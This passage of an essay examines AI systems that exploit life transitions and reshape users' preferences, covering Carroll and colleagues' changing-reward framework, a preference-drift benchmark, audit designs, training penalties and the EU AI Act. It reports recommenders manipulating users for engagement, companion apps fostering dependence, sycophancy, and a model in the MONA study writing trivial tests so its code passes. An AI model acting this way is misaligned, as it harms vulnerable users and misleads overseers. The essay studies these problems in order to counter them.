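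For the bus pass, the figures might be 4% for settled residents, 12% for newcomers who have had time to unpack and 13% for newcomers in the chaos of the first week. Nearly all of the increase would then come from need.

A company could estimate the second bracket by showing new parents the same cot advertisement at randomly chosen hours. That comparison is imperfect because a parent at 3 a.m. is both more tired and listening to the baby cry, which may remind her of a real need. To help separate these effects, the company could ask a random half of the night's buyers to confirm their orders the next afternoon. If far fewer of them kept the cot than buyers who weren't asked, the late hour probably did more than remind them of a need, although some would forget to confirm.

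A quicker check is whether the sender could truthfully explain the timing and still expect the offer to work. The council could tell new residents that it is writing because they may not know the buses yet. The feed's offer would probably stop working if its owner admitted that it was timed for when people are exhausted and more likely to buy.

The midwife passes easily because feeding a newborn is a new problem. The stop-smoking clinic is a harder case because a heart diagnosis also frightens people. But the diagnosis makes smoking more dangerous for the patient, so some fear is warranted and may help the patient judge the offer well. The clinic would be exploiting the patient's shock if it phoned an hour after the diagnosis and enrolled them in an expensive programme when they were too shaken to follow the conversation.

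Life insurance also meets a new need, because a child now depends on the parent's income. The words "in the same way" matter because an insurer could show a price table to parents of four-year-olds but a crying infant and a countdown clock to parents of newborns. Both groups have a dependent child, so need does not explain the difference.

The widower has a new need for company in the evenings, and the app meets some of it by talking to him. Discouraging him from going to dinner leaves him with less company, so it does not meet that need. If the app discourages him but not users with settled lives, the most likely explanation is that loneliness has made him easier to keep at home.

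### Where the test fails

A companion app that discouraged every user from seeing friends would pass the first step, because it would treat the widower the same as everyone else. It would still be manipulative by most of the definitions above. The test detects only problems that come from timing, so it cannot replace a general definition of manipulation.

Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. A shop might show the cot to everyone awake at 3 a.m. and sell it mostly to exhausted parents. Comparing only what users see would reveal no difference between them, so an investigator also has to compare how they respond.

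Sellers can make people feel they need something, for example by persuading an anxious parent that she needs a breathing monitor. Her purchase will then seem to meet a need created by the birth. Showing that the need is real takes evidence other than her belief, such as medical advice about her baby. For products that are mostly a matter of taste, there may be no such evidence.

The arithmetic also has a weakness. Need and a lowered guard can reinforce each other, so the share attributed to each depends on which is counted first. Suppose that 0.3% of exhausted people without a baby would buy the cot. Counting the lowered guard first attributes only 0.2 points to it and 4.7 to need, whereas counting need first attributed 3 points to the lowered guard. A seller would prefer the smaller figure, but the larger one is right for judging the sale, because the parent does have a baby and the question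 is what she would have done if she had been rested. Almost every offer to a new parent benefits a little from tiredness, and the test still gives no threshold for how much is too much.

Some people never return to a settled state that an investigator could use as a baseline. A chronic illness may not end, and a widower may remain lonely for years. The system itself may be what keeps them from settling. Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues argue in *Vulnerable by Design* that a recommender's design can make people vulnerable whatever their personal characteristics. A companion app that keeps a widower away from his friends prolongs the loneliness that makes him want to talk to it. His later behaviour would then be a poor baseline, and an investigator would have to compare him with widowers who do not use the app. Even if his life did settle, the app might have changed what he wants by then, so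 his later approval would not show whether it had manipulated him.

Finally, taking advantage of a lowered guard may sometimes be justified. Noggle describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away seems to act rightly on balance, although it would have been better to find another way. Similarly, a clinic might approach a smoker after a diagnosis, when he is too frightened to make his usual excuses for not quitting. The clinic would be relying on his lowered guard, but he had already decided to quit and had tried for years, whereas the parent at 3 a.m. had made no such decision about the cot.

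## Whose preferences count when the person is changing

The smoker had wanted to quit for years, so the clinic could defend its timing by pointing to his own wishes. A natural test of any help is whether it serves what the person wants. This test is easy to apply in settled life, because what people want mostly stays the same from month to month.

What a person wants before, during and after a transition such as a birth or a bereavement can differ, and there is a reason to doubt each set of wants. A woman planning her first maternity leave has never been a mother. In the months after the birth, she is exhausted. After a year, she knows what motherhood is like, but social media feeds and chatbot answers may have helped form what she now wants. A system meant to give her what she wants has to aim at one of these sets of wants or a mixture of them, and that choice determines which influence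 counts as help.

### What the earlier self could not know

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that nobody can rationally decide whether to have a first child by imagining what it would be like. The usual method, which follows decision theory, is to list the possible outcomes, estimate how good and how likely each one is, and choose the option with the highest expected value. Paul objects that someone who has never had a child cannot estimate how good the outcomes would be.

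Paul compares the prospective parent with Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment by Frank Jackson. Mary knows all the science of colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Until she sees red, she cannot know what seeing it is like, or whether she will find it joyful or frightening. Paul calls such an experience epistemically transformative, because people can learn what it is like only by having it. For most people, parenthood is also personally transformative, meaning it changes what they care about most.

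Paul argues that babysitting and other parents' stories cannot show someone what having a child would be like for her, just as a description of Vegemite does not tell anyone how it tastes. Many of the surveys she cites found parents less satisfied than other people, so someone who went by this evidence about strangers instead of her own feelings would have to stay childless even if she had always longed for a child. In a footnote, Paul adds that a person might rightly expect to dislike parenthood by her present preferences, but then be glad of it because having the child changed those preferences.

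The main reply is to treat the unknown value as one more uncertainty, which the philosopher Richard Pettigrew calls fine-graining. Suppose a woman thinks parenthood has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Its expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4, which she can compare with the value she assigns to staying childless. Other parents' reports can help her set the probabilities. Paul answers that a choice based on such reports is not authentic, because it does not come from imagining her own future.

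There is also evidence against Paul's pessimism. *Transformative Experience*, a review of the debate by Villiger (2024), cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022) in which people predicted their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Other critics say parenthood is similar enough to familiar experiences that people can roughly imagine it.

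These replies may show that the woman can decide rationally, but an assistant needs to know whether the wishes she stated before the birth still hold afterwards. In the example, having the child was a reasonable choice even though there was a 40% chance that she would regret it. Her instructions about childcare, work or money could likewise be reasonable when she gave them and wrong a year later.

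### A later self that influence helped to make

Asking people afterwards whether they are glad of an influence may not avoid this problem, even though they know the new life by then. In a paper on nudges, Pettigrew discusses an objection by Paul and Cass Sunstein (2019). If a nudge leads someone into an experience that changes their values, they may approve of the nudge only because their values have changed. For example, a parent who has come to love expensive baby brands because of a feed will probably be grateful for it.

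Transitions may make this problem worse. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites research suggesting that people are most likely to come to like what they have chosen when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A first-time parent has few settled preferences about prams, so she may come to like whichever one her feed leads her to buy.

In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew argues that someone facing a choice such as whether to adopt a child should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. They should decide using their current beliefs about what will happen and a weighted average of how much each self values the outcomes.

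Suppose a new mother is deciding whether to return to full-time work. Her past self values returning at +8, her present self at −2 and her later self at −4. With equal weights, the average is about +0.7, so she should return. With weights of 0.2 for the past self, 0.5 for the present self and 0.3 for the later self, the average is −0.6, so she should not.

The result therefore depends on the weights and on whether different selves' numbers are comparable. Carroll and colleagues point out in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons. If each self could choose its own numbers, earlier and later selves could each exaggerate their preferences to outvote the other. An AI system that changes someone's values also adds a future self who approves of the change, so the system can affect the average used to judge it.

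Agnes Callard questions whether such a change comes down to one decision. In *Aspiration* (2018), she describes people who work gradually towards values they do not yet fully hold. A student might take a classical music class because she wants to learn to love the music, but for now she needs other incentives to stay awake. Her reasons are provisional, and she expects to understand better ones later. Becoming a parent can also be gradual, as people spend months reading, visiting friends' babies and practising patience.

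Callard's account suggests a way to tell help from interference. An assistant supports a change the student is already trying to make when it finds her another symphony, but not when it gradually replaces the symphonies with something easier to sell. However, many transitions, such as losing a spouse or receiving an unexpected diagnosis, do not begin with an aspiration. The account also relies on the later self to show what the earlier efforts were for, and an AI system may have influenced that self too.

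### Five standards

The simplest rule is to serve a person's earlier preferences. This works for a couple who agree before their baby is born to spend no more than $300 on a cot, and whose feed then offers them a $2,000 one at three in the morning. But the rule fails for Charlie, an invented user in the paper by Carroll and colleagues. His therapy chatbot learns what he wants while he still endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, and it keeps encouraging that thinking when he might otherwise have begun to question it.

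Later preferences are a better guide for a patient who dreads rehabilitation after a stroke but is glad of it six months later. But Carroll and colleagues describe a case in which an assistant trained on a user's future satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health leads to more satisfaction than encouraging her to eat well. The user, Alice, ends up truly satisfied with a diet that would have horrified her at the start.

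Serving a person's current preferences respects a new mother who used to love horror films and now cannot bear them. This approach fails when a system can make people easier to please by changing what they want. A companion app could lead a widower to want only its company and then meet his wishes every evening.

The natural shift, meaning the change that would have happened without the system, is a good standard for that widower. If he would have started wanting to see friends again within a year, the app should serve that later preference. But some people would naturally have stopped wanting company altogether, and this standard gives the app no reason to help them want it again.

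Ashton and Franklin propose consulting people's meta-preferences, meaning what they want to want. Someone can enjoy a film but wish they didn't, which the researchers call a guilty pleasure, or dislike exercise and regret disliking it. People also have preferences about their future tastes. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, so a recipe app that changed his taste would benefit him. People may also care how the change comes about. Many would welcome a change that came from learning something but resent the same change if an outside party had engineered it.

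This standard explains why helping the smoker is different from selling the cot. It works less well for a mother who enjoys an hour's rest but feels guilty about it. She may wish she did not want to rest, and a system that followed this wish would help her exhaust herself. Illness or the recommender itself can also change a person's meta-preferences.

A change in someone's choices does not show whether their earlier or later preferences should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes participants whose moral decisions came to depend on fewer of the facts they were given. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have stopped considering all the information. Similarly, a parent who now chooses baby food in ten seconds could be experienced or worn out.

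### Bob, Diana and the same set of numbers

Carroll and colleagues turned the choice between standards into a mathematical problem. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has a separate set of scores, or reward function, for every cognitive state a person might be in, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process has only one. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person judges the system, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can move the person from one state to another.

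One action can therefore have several scores. If a policy scores best according to every state the person could reach, the system should follow it. Otherwise, the problem is called normatively ambiguous, and someone has to decide which scores count.

Their simplest example has two states. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a believer. If it then stops, he goes back to his original views. His scores for each step are as follows.

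| | System shows none | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob's score | 10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob's score | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system runs for three steps and Bob starts with his original views. If it shows him nothing, his views never change. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, he judges the first step by his original views and the next two by his new ones. Scoring each step by his preferences at the time gives a total of −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Each standard gives a different pair of totals for these two cases.

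| Whose scores count | Never show | Always show | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Bob | 30 | −300 | Never show |
| Later Bob, after the last step | 30 | 300 | Always show |
| Bob at each step | 30 | 100 | Always show |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | 30 | −300 | Never show |

Judging by the table, earlier preferences and the natural shift seem to be the better standards. But Carroll and colleagues give a second example with exactly the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise, which she resents while she is tired. Once she has exercised, she feels energetic and wants the trainer to urge her every time, even when she is tired again. Under the two standards by which Bob would have been left alone, Diana stays on the sofa, while the two by which he would have been converted have the trainer get her to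 exercise.

Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want it to encourage Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can do both, because the scores are identical. The same could happen with two widowers, one whose app talks him out of seeing his friends and one whose app talks him into rejoining his choir. Both might object at first and approve later, with equal strength. To tell the cases apart, the designers would need information beyond the scores, such as how each app persuaded its user and what it left him able to do.

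Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards, including versions of four of the five above. Their model cannot directly express meta-preferences, which they list as a limitation. Every standard either rewarded influence that seemed undesirable in at least one example or was too cautious to be practical.

Even serving earlier preferences can require changing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he is unhappy at every step. Following the natural shift in his preferences, the one that would happen without the system, does no better, because he would have kept his ambition. Someone who has always dreamed of emigrating could be in the same position.

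The most careful standard on the list allows a policy only if every possible self likes it at least as much as having no system. Free bus maps for newcomers would probably pass. For both Bob and Diana, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, because Bob's original self objects to any conspiracy theories and Diana's tired self objects to any encouragement. A grief counsellor who followed this rule could not invite a reluctant widower to a meeting.

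These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues chose the scores themselves, so the examples show that a standard can fail but not how often it would fail with real people. They also assumed that the system knows everyone's preferences perfectly, which makes the result more troubling, since better measurement would not remove the disagreement. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often help friends through large changes in acceptable ways without a theory of which self to serve.

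Kanwal and Tran suggest focusing on how preferences change rather than on any one set of preferences. They want systems to keep that process coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, free of manipulation and open to the person's approval on reflection. This would help with the widowers, since only one app leaves its user with friends who can challenge what it tells him. But the approval condition brings back the original difficulty, because the person's earlier and later selves may approve of different things.

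### An assistant that serves the old self

Developers who fear influencing people could build assistants that never let users change. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, serving those preferences means showing him such theories indefinitely. If he loses interest, the best way to serve the preferences the system learned is to convert him again. Regularly asking him what he wants may not help, because the system has kept him asking for more.

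Lock-in can occur even when a system isn't designed to hold anyone back. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that personalised assistants optimise for the preferences they have currently inferred, and so fail to allow for changes in the user. After a man's wife dies, an assistant might keep suggesting restaurants for two because he had liked them for ten years.

In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models keep up with such changes. They generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users. Life events changed some of the users' preferences, and the users mentioned these events without stating their new preferences. Later in the history, a model had to choose which of five replies best suited the user. When a preference had changed, one of the wrong replies usually matched the old preference.

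In one case, a restaurant owner asks for support after a break-up and enjoys replies full of stories and imagery. Over the next two months, her restaurant burns down and is rebuilt, and she wins a heritage award. By December, she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for a "confidence jolt". A reply based on her old preference would tell a story about an advocate walking to City Hall at dawn, but the correct reply gives her three steps for the next day.

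Li and colleagues tested 25 models on 4,245 questions. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% correctly, and ten models did worse than the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only questions that language models had failed to answer in five other tests without the history. Comparing the kinds of question is more informative. Every model did worse on questions about changed preferences than on questions about unchanged ones, by 2.7 percentage points on average. When models were wrong, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly across the wrong answers.

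Those gaps are small, but a smaller test of newer models gives a clearer result. Li and colleagues tested models on 200 questions about changed preferences, keeping only the relevant conversations in the history. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. More than half of each model's wrong answers matched the old preference. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. The models therefore had more trouble inferring the change than finding the right conversation.

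Search tools did not help either. An assistant that looks up past messages about emotional support will find the ones about stories and imagery but miss the one about the fire, because it never mentions how the user likes to be comforted.

It is less clear how far an assistant should infer a new preference from an event. To make their simulation realistic, Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks. Every two weeks, participants described a new experience they had planned, listed six preferences it might affect and rated them on a seven-point scale. They rated the same preferences again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points.

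By that measure, an assistant that assumed a large change after every event would usually be wrong. The figure is also a poor guide to births and bereavements. Most participants were single and under 40, about 87% worked in data annotation or AI training, and they reported on experiences they had planned. The estimate leaves out events that participants cancelled or delayed, which could have shown how much ratings change without the event.

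The benchmark's correct answers depend on a similar judgment. In a check of 60 questions, a majority of the three people who read about the event picked the intended new preference on 87% of them. But they had to choose one of five options, and a real restaurant owner might still want a story the night before a debate. An assistant that assumes every new mother now wants short, practical answers has replaced her earlier preferences with a stereotype. Asking her would often be better, since one sentence from the user improved the models' answers so much.

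### Consent given in advance

In another version of her story, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that request and order a burger. If she made the first request because she expected moments like this, there is a good case for following it, since she knew what the temptation would be like and what she would say when it came.

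Ashton and Franklin suggest asking for someone's consent before making a recommendation that is likely to change their preferences. They compare this to film ratings, which warn viewers about content in advance. A shopping app could tell an expectant father that people who follow its baby channel tend to spend more on new goods and lose interest in second-hand ones, then let him decide. An honest warning would require evidence of how the app's recommendations affect people, and an average effect might not apply to him.

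They also suggest that a recommender show users what it thinks they like. A mother who spent one frightening night watching videos about sick infants could then say that this was not a new interest, and the system would treat that night as an exception. Asking users to check these guesses could also reveal a change that an assistant had missed.

Asking people what they want has limits, because their answers depend on how and when someone asks. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people expressed different preferences depending on how a question was worded, or on whether they had to choose, rate or price the options. An exhausted parent who sees a consent screen at three in the morning may agree to something she would refuse when rested. It would be safer to ask her in the afternoon, and safer still before the birth, except that she would then be agreeing to things about a life she does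 not yet know.

Advance consent is weakest when the event was unforeseen. A healthy woman of 30 might tell her assistant to protect her career above everything else, and at 34 learn that she has a serious illness. Her instruction was sincere, but she was not thinking of this situation when she gave it. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that past commitments may bind people less as their psychological connections to their earlier selves weaken. If illness has changed what she cares about, her old instruction may now have less authority over her.

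Letting the later self cancel any instruction would create the opposite problem, because the system itself could have caused the change of mind. A widower might ask a companion app to encourage him to see friends, then cancel the request because the app has made him dependent on it. The app could require him to confirm the cancellation after a few weeks without using it, but this might be cruel if he really had come to prefer solitude.

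People can give better advance instructions about how a system may influence them than about what they will want. Someone could ask for no advertisements between midnight and six, or for a week's delay before any large purchase they would not have considered a year earlier. These rules do not depend on predicting a birth, an illness or a death, but they can still do harm in situations nobody foresaw. A week's delay is useful before buying a $2,000 cot, but not before buying a hospital bed for a husband who comes home on Friday. The person needs a way to lift the rule, and a company that profits from the sale has a reason to have its system persuade them to lift it.

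## Audits, training rules and law

A company that profits when users abandon rules they set for themselves is a poor judge of whether its system persuades them to do so. Outsiders usually can't see the training data, the operator's instructions or the sales records, but anyone can test the system by asking it for advice.

### An audit with invented numbers

Suppose a consumer group suspects that a furniture shop's chat assistant pushes expensive products on people who have just moved house. The group writes 1,000 questions, such as whether a $300 sofa bed is good enough or the $900 one is worth the money. It sends each question twice, in separate conversations. One version adds that the customer moved two weeks ago, and the other adds that the customer has lived in the same flat for ten years. The group then counts how often the assistant pushes the expensive option in each version.

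An assistant with nothing to sell might also answer these customers differently, so the group needs a neutral baseline. If the shop uses a model that anyone can rent, the group can send the same messages to that model without the shop's instructions. If the group suspects that training on sales caused the behaviour, it needs the model from before that training, and the developer may have the only copy.

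| Share of replies that push the expensive option | Just moved | Settled | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's assistant | 30% | 12% | 18 points |
| Neutral baseline | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The excess is 18 − 2 = 16 percentage points, the same difference-in-differences that Jiang and colleagues calculated for anxious and poor customers. The group calculates its standard error by adding up p(1 − p)/1,000 for the four cells and taking the square root, which gives about 2.2 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 12 to 20 points. With 100 conversations per cell, it would run from about 2 to 30 points.

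This calculation treats the conversations as independent. If the group had written 50 questions and asked each 20 times, replies to the same question would resemble one another, and even a modest correlation of 0.1 could make the true interval as wide as 9 to 23 points. Jiang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole scenarios instead of single replies.

A shopping feed is harder to test because the group cannot enter a message saying that the user is moving. The group would have to run pairs of accounts for some time, then use one account in each pair to search for removal vans and change the delivery address. Long-running accounts would also help test chat assistants that remember their users. Single-conversation tests cannot detect an assistant that begins shifting a user's preferences after months of use, once the user has moved.

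### Why an excess is not yet manipulation

People who have just moved need furniture, so some of the 16 points could come from suggestions that an honest salesperson would make to anyone with an empty flat. The baseline doesn't account for these suggestions, because a model with no sales goal is unlikely to promote anything, even to customers who would benefit.

The group therefore has to check how many pushes are exploitative in Jiang and colleagues' sense, meaning they use the customer's situation as leverage. Sympathy and explaining the costs do not count. Suppose raters who don't know which assistant wrote each reply find exploitative pushes in 9% of the shop's replies to movers and 1% of replies in each of the other three cells. The excess of exploitative pushes is then 8 points, with an interval of about 6 to 10. The remaining 8 points of the original excess could be ordinary selling.

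Raters find exploitation harder to recognise than pushing. The two people who checked replies for Jiang and colleagues scored 0.90 for agreement on whether a reply pushed the option and 0.69 on whether it exploited the customer, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the open models' replies, the trained detectors missed 15% to 29% of exploitative pushes aimed at vulnerable customers, for whom mistakes matter most, and 8% to 16% of those aimed at the controls. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and exploitative sentences may share most of their words.

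The group can also apply the earlier test for timing by keeping the need the same and changing only the customer's state. It could compare customers who have all just moved and have no bed, some with a sister helping them choose and others who have barely slept for a week. If the assistant pushes the expensive bed on 30% of the tired customers and 29% of the others, need probably explains most of what the first audit found. If the figures are 30% and 15%, the assistant is responding to exhaustion.

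Even a clear result may not show who is responsible. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors to distinguish pushes that came from an operator's goal from those a model made on its own. When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal, the detectors did little better than chance on models they had not seen in training, ranking an operator-driven push above a spontaneous one 53% of the time. Two people who tried the same task on 50 such replies were right 56% and 66% of the time. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction raised their score from 53% to 84%.

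Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require operators to register their commercial goals so that an auditor could look them up. A register would help with goals that operators write into a system's instructions, but operators can't register a goal if they haven't noticed that the system picked it up from sales data.

### Penalising changes to the user

A developer can act earlier than an auditor by changing what training rewards. In a 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change its users, and then penalising changes that stray too far from a path considered safe.

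They began with records of what users had been shown and what they chose. From these, they trained a model to estimate each user's current preferences and to predict how those preferences would develop under a different recommender. Let e(x, u) be the engagement that item x gets from someone with preferences u. An ordinary recommender tries to raise e(x, uₜ), where uₜ is what the user prefers at that moment, including anything the recommender has taught them to like. The penalised version tries to raise

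e(x, uₜ) + ν₁ · e(x, u₀) + ν₂ · e(x, nₜ),

where u₀ is what the user preferred at the start, nₜ is what they would prefer after a natural shift, and the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty. An item that appeals only to a user whom the recommender has changed does well on the first term and badly on the other two.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users who became more predictable, and so easier to engage, when their preferences moved towards certain points. The table gives average totals per user.

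| Recommender | Engagement | Same items judged by starting preferences | Same items judged by natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender gained the most engagement by changing users so much that their earlier selves would have got nothing from what they now watched. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss few companies would accept voluntarily.

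Those figures assume that developers can observe how users really change. When Carroll and colleagues trained the recommender using only their learned model of users, the penalty still worked, and engagement fell by about 14%. But the learned model overestimated the sum of the three scores for the unpenalised recommender, putting it at 7.17 when the true sum was 3.36. It still ranked the recommenders correctly, so a developer could rely on it to choose between two designs but not to estimate how much harm either would do.

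Life transitions are difficult for this method because both safe paths become unreliable. If the safe path is a new mother's starting preferences, the method penalises a feed for adapting to tastes that changed on their own. If it is the natural shift, the method needs a forecast of how her tastes would have changed anyway. A model trained mostly on settled users may predict hardly any change, and the penalty would then discourage the feed from moving away from her old tastes.

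An average can also hide the problem completely. In the earlier worked example, the video service made an average net gain of 12.6 units by pushing clips on someone in transition, and 30% of those pushes worked. To make these pushes unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed 42 units for each user whose preferences changed, since 0.30 × 42 = 12.6. But averaged over all users, the push made a net loss even without a penalty. A developer who tested the system on the average user would conclude it needed no penalty.

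Kanwal and Tran propose limits on influence instead of a penalty for it. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, which for teaching software might be a human tutor. One limit caps the gap at any moment, and another caps the sum of the gaps over time. If a feed raises the share of new goods that a parent chooses from five in ten to seven in ten, the gap is two. Counted weekly, a craze that lasts a week adds 2 to the sum, and a taste that lasts a year adds 104.

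Such a limit suits timed influence well because it restricts how much a person's preferences change rather than how strongly the system tries to change them. The system would reach the limit soonest with the people who are easiest to change. But Kanwal and Tran offer only a mathematical sketch, without an experiment, and someone would still have to choose the baseline and how much change to allow.

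### Ignoring reward gained by changing the user

A penalty requires developers to decide which changes are bad. To try to avoid this, *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the system no credit for any gain that comes from changing the user. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage by acting on it deliberately. A person's political beliefs are one example.

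In one example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the way. An agent trained the ordinary way learns to shove the person into the river and take the short path. Under the new rule, training scores the agent as if the person had stayed on the path, so shoving gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

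For a feed, the delicate part is what the user likes. If a new father becomes interested in cycling without the feed's influence, the feed may show him bicycles and the clicks count. If the feed caused the interest, the extra clicks do not count. The video service expected to gain 15.6 units from pushing clips on someone in transition. That gain would no longer count, but the 3-unit loss from pushing them would, so the service would have no reason to do it.

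To calculate the score, developers have to estimate how the user would have changed under some default. They can simulate a recommender they trust, assume a simple rule for how tastes develop, or assume the user's preferences stay as they are now. Farquhar and colleagues show that experiments alone cannot identify how the user would have changed once effects build up over several steps, so the estimate has to rest partly on assumptions.

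They tested the three defaults in the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built. Readers' interests changed less than under ordinary training, accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. The penalty was far smaller than in the other simulation, although the two used different users and measures.

Readers' interests still drifted because the simulation made people more interested in whatever they saw. Even a recommender that chose at random changed those interests somewhat. Removing the incentive is enough only if accidental changes are unlikely to do harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. If life transitions make people easier to influence, they also make accidental changes more likely, so stability is least plausible during a transition.

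The rule also covers only the routes that developers name. Farquhar and colleagues treated building readers' loyalty to the service as acceptable. A companion app trained the same way would have no incentive to change what a widower wants, but it could still be rewarded for becoming part of his evening routine.

### Short horizons and better feedback

A short horizon removes the reward for influencing users gradually, but it also stops a system from learning useful long-term plans, such as a course of exercises after a stroke. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-step horizon but adds an overseer's estimate of how useful each action will prove later to that action's immediate reward. The overseer must not base this estimate on what happened after the action.

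In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. When training instead rewarded each step only for its immediate result and an overseer's approval, the model earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it had not written.

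A health service could use this method to approve an early reminder because a physiotherapist expects it to help, and the system would learn nothing from what patients later spend. The protection disappears if the overseer is a program that the company has trained on subscription renewals, because the program's scores would bring outcomes back into the reward. The researchers found that long-range exploitation can reappear when approval depends on outcomes.

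A system trained this way cannot discover good strategies that its overseer fails to recognise. The method also cannot prevent faults that are rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a lonely user. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited.

Developers have to deal with flattery in the training reward. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward with a separate penalty for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The test compared a model's ratings of the same text when the user claimed to like it and when the user claimed to dislike it. A larger penalty narrowed the gap between the ratings but didn't close it, and scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The same approach might work when a parent asks whether an expensive baby monitor is worth buying and obviously hopes to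 hear yes.

A company may have its own reasons to stop rewarding approval directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of chat models in commercial use, reports that programs trained to predict a thumbs up were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where polite flattery is common, and often didn't give one to useful clarifying questions. After a failed experiment, the team used these predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate replies. This reduces the pressure that Williams and colleagues studied but does not remove it.

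Sharma and colleagues suggest adding a signal for whether a reply leaves users better able to decide for themselves, because ratings of immediate satisfaction may miss later effects. Nobody has shown that such a signal would protect people going through life transitions.

### Hiding the transition from the system

The simplest training rule is to keep life events out of the data, but a system can often infer them from other signals. Leaving them out also prevents useful help, such as bus maps for newcomers or filters that hide advertisements from grieving people. A company could instead limit which parts of its system can use the information. For example, it could let the assistant see that a customer has had a baby but hide this from the software that ranks paid products. This is harder when the same model writes the answer and chooses the product.

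Another option is to give the system the signal and correct how it responds. *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2026) does this for details such as gender and age. The method counts how many different people in each group have liked each item. It uses these counts to interpret how a recommendation list changes when a user mentions belonging to the group, and to decide how strongly to correct the change. For groups with fewer than 30 people, it blends the group's figures with those of all users.

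A similar table for recent movers might show that they want lamps, but not extended warranties, more than other people do. The correction would then leave the lamps in and take the warranties out. But the table relies on past data, so if movers bought warranties last year because a system pressed them at a bad moment, it would list warranties as something movers like.

### What the EU's AI Act covers

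Companies in the EU have had to comply with the AI Act's prohibitions since 2 February 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Two of the prohibitions in Article 5 could apply to influence timed to life transitions.

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that materially distort someone's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

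Both bans can apply even if no one intended the result. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques earn approval from the people who rate its answers. The first ban covers such a system even if its provider did not intend the manipulation and the software is merely following a pattern.

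The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation, as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions where significant harm is likely. The exception depends on whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A company that never tested how its system treats people in transition would have a weak argument that the harm was unforeseeable if the test was obvious and inexpensive to run.

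Companies that break either ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Its guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

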